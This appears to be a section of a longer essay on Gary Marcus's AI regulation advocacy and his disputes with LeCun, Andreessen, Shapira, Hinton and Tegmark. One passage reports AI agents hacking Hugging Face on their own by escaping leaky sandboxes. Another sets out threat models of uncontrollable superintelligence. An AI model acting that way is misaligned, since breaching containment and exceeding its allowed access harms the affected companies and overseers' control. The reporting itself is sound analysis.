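| Before release | A safety case that outside scientists review | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Companies assess the impact of high-risk uses |
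| After release | Monitoring, with power to recall a system | Independent audits | Continuous monitoring by companies |
| Internationally | A global agency | Global standards, with the US in the lead | No agency proposed, but support for the EU's approach |

Marcus and Altman seemed to agree about most things, and both told Senator Lindsey Graham that they wanted an agency, but they wanted to regulate different products. Altman had in mind future systems on the way to AGI. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was not for what models could do at the time, according to Hendrix. Marcus had come to Washington because he was worried about the chatbots already on sale, including OpenAI's own, and Altman's licenses might have done nothing about those.

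Montgomery was closer to Marcus in caring about present harms, but she wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Hirono saw that a regulator would have trouble sorting general-purpose systems by use, because a person can ask the same chatbot for a joke or for help with election fraud.

Marcus also warned about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. He said rules could become so burdensome that only the largest companies could comply, while little changed for the public. Hawley thought capture was what usually happened to agencies, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits but thought they would be too slow, since they could take a decade. Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts were slower than Congress. "Yes, I do, in some ways," Marcus replied. On copyright, at least,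 the courts have been faster. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 over its use of pirated books, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion about a year later, while Congress has still not created the agency.

On June 13, Marcus (2023) added detail in *Replies to Senate Queries*, suggesting simple registration for small research releases and much closer scrutiny for large ones. For a large release, the company would have to make a safety case, and outside experts could demand more data or further safeguards. He also wanted audits after release, along with licensing and watermarking of AI systems so that people could trace harm to its source. He offered the organization chart of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines in the United States, as a starting point for the agency.

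The comparison with medicines is useful but imperfect, because a drug trial tests a treatment for a particular condition, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything, and its maker may change it every few weeks. Reviewers could test for known dangers but not every use. Marcus did not explain how much evidence would be enough.

His most radical answer concerned copyright. He wanted companies to use copyrighted work only if its owners opted in, and to pay for it. After perhaps three years, systems that could not identify and compensate their sources would lose legal access to copyrighted material. But in June 2025 the judge in the Anthropic case ruled that, under American law, training on books the company had bought was fair use, although keeping a library of pirated ones was not.

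### The EU AI Act

In November 2023 the European Union was close to finishing its AI Act when Germany, France and Italy objected to part of it. Fortune (2023) reported that they rejected binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other companies build on, and wanted providers such as OpenAI to regulate themselves. Marcus pushed for binding rules, having already told the Senate that the technology companies' preferred plan boiled down to "Trust us". Other experts made a similar case in an open letter to the leaders of the three countries, Euronews (2023) reported. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17 and took him back within five days, which did not help the companies' case for self-regulation.

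Negotiators kept the binding rules in the agreement they reached on December 8. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Marcus got much of the transparency he wanted, but not an FDA-style requirement that companies get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Many politicians, researchers and campaigners fought for these rules, and there is no good evidence that his advocacy was decisive.

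Marcus wrote in the fall of 2023 that he had first suggested a CERN-like institution for AI in 2017, with medicine in mind. He was pleased that Bengio, Hinton and others now supported much of what he and Altman had advocated in the Senate. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, later called for a "CERN for AI" too. Marcus had wanted a neutral institution for the whole world, whereas the Centre for Future Generations' version is meant to revive Europe's technology industry as well as produce trustworthy AI.

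### What the United States did

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Biden's administration also set up a national AI safety institute, which tested some models before release, but only with the companies' agreement.

In May 2023 Altman put a licensing agency first on his list of proposals for Senator Kennedy. Marcus worried that year that the companies would shape regulation to suit themselves. By 2025 OpenAI opposed licensing, and in May Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership.

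The United States later got something close to licensing without passing a law. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

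This arrangement includes two of the things Marcus asked Kennedy for, a government check before release and the power to withdraw a system. But he also wanted independent scientists to examine the systems, and companies to be far more open about how the systems worked and what data went into them.

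## His disputes with LeCun, accelerationists and doomers

People who opposed Marcus on one question often agreed with him on another. Most of the accounts of these disputes that are easy to find are his own, because he wrote about them in his newsletter while many of his opponents replied in tweets. Yann LeCun's side is better documented than most because he presented it in essays and interviews.

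### LeCun, from favorite critic to opponent

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. When he and Marcus were on better terms, LeCun posted a photograph of the two of them on Facebook and called Marcus his favorite critic. In 2017 they debated at New York University, with the philosopher David Chalmers moderating. Marcus sent LeCun a list of points on which he thought they agreed, and LeCun quickly accepted it. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus recalls a pleasant dinner afterward.

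By Marcus's account, his relationship with LeCun changed on January 2, 2018, when he published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. He argued that deep learning needed other techniques alongside it to reach general intelligence, and LeCun dismissed the paper on Twitter as "mostly wrong". In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and took down the demo after three days because of its biased and false answers. Marcus says that he and LeCun were no longer speaking by then, and that there was brief talk of a libel suit.

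ChatGPT came out two weeks later, and LeCun began to sound like Marcus. In January 2023 he told reporters that ChatGPT was "nothing revolutionary". He then tweeted that he was correcting a public misperception, not criticizing OpenAI, according to Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’* In February he called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI, a phrase Marcus soon adopted. Marcus reposted LeCun's answers from a Twitter question session and joked that he could have written nearly every word himself. He also hinted that he was ready to make peace, but any truce was brief.

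### Who said it first

Their agreement made one quarrel worse, because Marcus thought LeCun was repeating his arguments without credit. He had complained about this in September 2022 in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*, which compared LeCun's remarks in an interview with the technology site ZDNET to earlier ones by Marcus. LeCun had said, for example, that the field had built a ladder but wanted to go to the moon. Marcus had written in the New Yorker in 2012 that a better ladder "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon".

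This is weak evidence of borrowing, since Marcus had introduced the line as an old parable. His main point had better support. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning should be one tool among many, and in 2022 LeCun called current deep learning models necessary but not sufficient. It was reasonable to expect LeCun to mention Marcus, whom he had dismissed.

LeCun told ZDNET that Marcus was a psychologist who had never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI. But Marcus had published several, many of them with Ernest Davis, who works in LeCun's department. ZDNET added a rebuttal from Marcus to the article, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*.

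Marcus said in 2022 that he would not accuse LeCun of plagiarism, because LeCun had probably reached his conclusions honestly. By November 2025 Marcus was accusing him of "plagiarism of ideas" and claiming that LeCun had become sharply critical of LLMs only when ChatGPT eclipsed Meta. Marcus's own 2022 post weakens that claim, because it quoted an essay, published before ChatGPT, in which LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning said that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. LeCun was not consistent, since he praised Galactica as "amazing work" a few months after that essay. But Marcus's examples show that LeCun failed to give credit, which is less serious than taking someone's ideas.

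### Learned world models or built-in symbols

The two men also disagreed about how to build something better than an LLM. They debated this at length in the magazine Noema in the summer of 2022. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun accepted that human-like AI needs to manipulate symbols, but thought a neural network could learn to do it from experience, as children learn arithmetic. They wrote that Marcus wanted programmers to build the ability in.

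Browning and LeCun used DALL-E as their example. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. Marcus saw such mistakes as part of the wall he had written about, while Browning and LeCun saw them as a hurdle that better networks might clear, as networks had cleared others. They added that researchers had been trying hybrid systems since the 1980s, often with much worse results than neural networks alone.

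In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus replied that they had misdescribed him. He said he had never claimed that symbol manipulation could not be learned, only that he thought it unlikely, and that a network that did learn it would still be a hybrid. He also pointed out that LeCun's most famous work relied on built-in structure. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors across a whole image, so it does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. Marcus asked why, if that was acceptable, a little built-in symbol manipulation was not. This is a good argument for building in some structure, but it doesn't show that the structure should be symbolic.

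LeCun proposed instead that machines learn how the world works mainly by watching it. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he described systems that learn intuitive physics from video, remember what they have learned and use it to plan. His design for this is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Suppose a video shows a ball rolling behind a sofa. A program that tried to predict every pixel would use much of its computation on the pattern of the carpet. JEPA turns the video into a more abstract description and predicts only that, so more of its computation can go toward predicting where the ball will come out.

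Marcus wants something closer to a database, with separate entries for the ball and its location that a program could look up and reason over. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, written around January 2026, he called LeCun's version "just another opaque, uninterpretable neural network" and doubted it would fix LLMs' problems.

Recent progress is awkward for both LeCun and Marcus. The language model that found most of the Riemann proof had neither LeCun's kind of world model nor Marcus's built-in knowledge, and it had learned to use a separate symbolic proof checker. This is closer to what Browning and LeCun expected of neural networks in 2022 than to what LeCun or Marcus said about LLMs in 2023. But mathematics is a poor test of whether a machine understands balls and sofas, so both men can still argue that LLMs lack something important.

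LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. Within a month he was in talks to raise money for a new company, AMI Labs, at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion, Smith (2025) reported. Marcus sided with LeCun over the departure because he thought Meta's managers should not tell him what to think about AI. He also praised LeCun for trying something new, though he doubted it would work. LeCun has not softened his own criticism of AI. He told an audience in April that "AI sucks" because systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

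### LeCun on risk and regulation

In 2023 Marcus and LeCun disagreed much more about policy than about technology. LeCun called the idea that AI threatened humanity's existence "preposterously ridiculous" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). That October he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research was counterproductive, and he accused companies that asked for regulation of seeking regulatory capture. Marcus thought LeCun had no plausible argument about risk, only a hope that everything would turn out all right.

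LeCun still holds this view. He told Forlini in an interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Forlini also asked about recent incidents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun replied that the agents had done what people asked, and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He called such incidents "totally preventable".

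That answer may work against people who think the agents were rebelling, but it is weak against Marcus, whose worry about MAI ("mediocre AI") risk never depended on machines rebelling. If the companies could have prevented the incidents and didn't, that is an argument for regulation.

### Andreessen and the case for speed

Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for moving fast. He published *Why AI Will Save the World* on June 6, 2023, three weeks after Marcus testified in the Senate. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). His firm's podcast summarized his position as letting the free market decide the future of AI (a16z, 2023).

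Andreessen (2023) argued that AI will not come to life and decide to kill people, because people own and control it like any other technology. He argued against regulation by comparing it with Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was harmful, and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his comparison, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are company heads who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win, because they know what they want from the law and the Baptists are naive.

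Any direct reply from Marcus to Andreessen's June essay is hard to find. But he shared some of Andreessen's suspicions, and had warned the Senate about regulatory capture. Andreessen concluded that the government should leave AI companies alone, while Marcus thought independent scientists should help write and apply the rules.

Andreessen was right that regulation can protect big companies. But OpenAI, the obvious example in 2023 of a company backing rules it would profit from, was opposing licenses by 2025, when it was far bigger and had more to protect. Andreessen's firm invested in AI start-ups, which stood to gain from light regulation, so his argument about motives applies to him too.

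In his second essay, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 16, Andreessen wrote that AI could save lives "if we let it", as Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reported. He concluded that slowing AI down would cost lives, which he called "a form of murder", and he named trust and safety work among the enemies of progress. Marcus answered on Twitter that optimism meant working on the risks, "not casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy". Jones (2023) quoted the tweet in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, but Andreessen does not seem to have replied.

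Andreessen's argument about delay deserves a better answer than a complaint about tone. If an AI system would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year means 1,000 more deaths. Andreessen did not make the same calculation for systems that cause harm, but regulators do sometimes ignore the harm caused by waiting.

Marcus had a partial answer. He told an interviewer that June that AI "not yet invented" might help with science, medicine and the care of old people. If the big benefits depend on a different kind of AI, slowing the release of chatbots delays very little. This argument was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now that language models are producing important mathematics. He could also point to the distinction he had drawn in the Senate between research and mass release.

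### The 1 percent tweet

Marcus's dispute with the doomers began with apparent agreement. In March 2023, Hinton told CBS it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. Marcus shared this on Twitter with a thought experiment about a 1 percent risk, and hundreds of people responded, including Elon Musk.

A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, so one could think extinction very unlikely and still want to spend a great deal on preventing it. Soon afterward Marcus explained that the 1 percent figure was "just a thought experiment" and that nobody had any idea of the real probability, but he added that "it's not 0%." When Dan Brickley, a Google researcher, wanted him to rank AI against other dangers, Marcus replied that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but that this was no reason to stop working on sepsis.

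By June he sounded much calmer. He said in an interview carried by the Taipei Times (2023) that existential threats could be "overblown" and he was not very concerned about extinction for now because "the scenarios are not that concrete". He had just declined to sign a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hinton and hundreds of others had signed it.

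His views had changed less than his tone. In March he had feared that terrorists using language models might start a nuclear war or spread a pathogen, and that many people could die even if humanity survived. In June he described a scenario in which someone used AI to manipulate the markets, America wrongly blamed Russia, and the quarrel escalated to nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he said. He was consistently more worried about catastrophes that would leave survivors than about extinction, and by June he thought talk of extinction was drawing attention away from those catastrophes.

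Still, his refusal to sign is hard to reconcile with the thought experiment. The statement gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent could have signed it. Marcus asked why people who really believed in the danger were working on AI. That was a fair question for Altman, but it applied less to Hinton, who had left Google the month before.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and had signed the statement, listed Marcus that week among the people who were not worried about AI killing everyone. He noted that Marcus did not expect AGI soon. The label fairly described Marcus's view of extinction, but it could mislead readers who didn't know how much he worried about AI's other risks.

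### What the doomers thought he was missing

The doomers' main objection was that Marcus had shown only that the LLMs of 2023 made foolish mistakes, while Eliezer Yudkowsky was worried about much more capable systems that did not exist yet. GPT-4's trouble with the word "third" is very weak evidence about whether those systems will be safe. If Marcus was right that hybrids were the way to AGI, success with his own research program would bring the danger closer.

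He accepted part of this and called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for later systems that might be harder to control. He also hoped that hybrids would be easier to inspect and therefore safer, but nobody had built such systems.

In May 2025 he debated the question for about two hours with Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a podcast on AI and extinction, and volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI. The episode description for *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) lists the two options as a p(doom) of about 50 percent and one below 1 percent. Shapira held the higher figure, as he had in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and described his own position as similar to Yudkowsky's.

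In June 2026 Shapira argued that godlike superintelligence is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems with human interests, and that even aligned superintelligence would lead to a lethal outcome. Marcus clearly disagreed with the first claim. He was much closer to Shapira on the second, since he had said in 2023 that nobody had a plan for controlling such a system.

A risk estimate below 1 percent requires more than expecting superintelligence to come later. With a 90 percent chance that people eventually build it, the overall risk stays under 1 percent only if the chance that it then kills everyone is below about 1.1 percent. Marcus therefore also needs to think that people will use the extra time to learn how to control it, or that humanity could survive if they didn't. Besides timelines, the debate had separate segments on whether AI could rapidly improve itself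 and on what Shapira called "Humanity's Immune System" in his chapter list.

Progress since then, including the Riemann proof, has made Shapira's first claim more plausible. It has done much less to settle the other two, which account for most of the gap between 1 percent and 50 percent.

### Hinton and Tegmark

Hinton had opposed Marcus for even longer than LeCun had. He once compared work on symbols to wasting time on gasoline engines when electric ones were obviously better. But when Hinton left Google in May 2023 and spoke about the dangers of AI, Marcus sent him a note of appreciation. A few days later Marcus wrote comments for the Daily Mail about how far their views had converged, and showed them to Hinton. Marcus reported in *AI risks, short-term and long* that they still differed on technical details but agreed that the risks were serious and that independent scientists should be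 involved.

Hinton and Marcus favored the same policy for nearly opposite reasons. Hinton thought neural networks understood the world and might soon be smarter than people. Marcus thought they did not understand it, and feared what would happen when people relied on them anyway. Better models should therefore make Hinton more worried and Marcus less worried, at least about mistakes.

In late November 2023 Hinton, LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued on Twitter about whether deep learning systems understand anything and how governments should regulate them. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, joined in. So did Cédric O, a former French minister then working with the AI start-up Mistral. Marcus scored the debate like a boxing match in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*. He gave LeCun the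 round on understanding, "after all we've been through", because he thought Hinton had offered an intuition but no real argument.

Tegmark was his overall winner, although the two had clashed only weeks earlier. Tegmark and his student Wes Gurnee had fed place names to Llama 2, Meta's language model, and recorded its internal activity. They found that a simple formula could estimate each place's latitude and longitude from that activity, and took this as evidence that the model had learned something like a map. Marcus and Davis completely disagreed. Nearby cities tend to appear in similar texts, so a network could pick up a rough geography from word patterns without being able to reason with it. The experiment showed that the model contained geographic information, which is more than one would expect from Marcus's account of LLMs, but it did not show that the model used that information as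 a map.

Marcus still backed Tegmark on regulation while European governments were deciding whether the AI Act would bind the makers of large models. He wrote that nearly every word Tegmark had said about it that week was true. He was amused that LeCun had sided with him on understanding, but thrilled to see Tegmark beating LeCun "where it counts".
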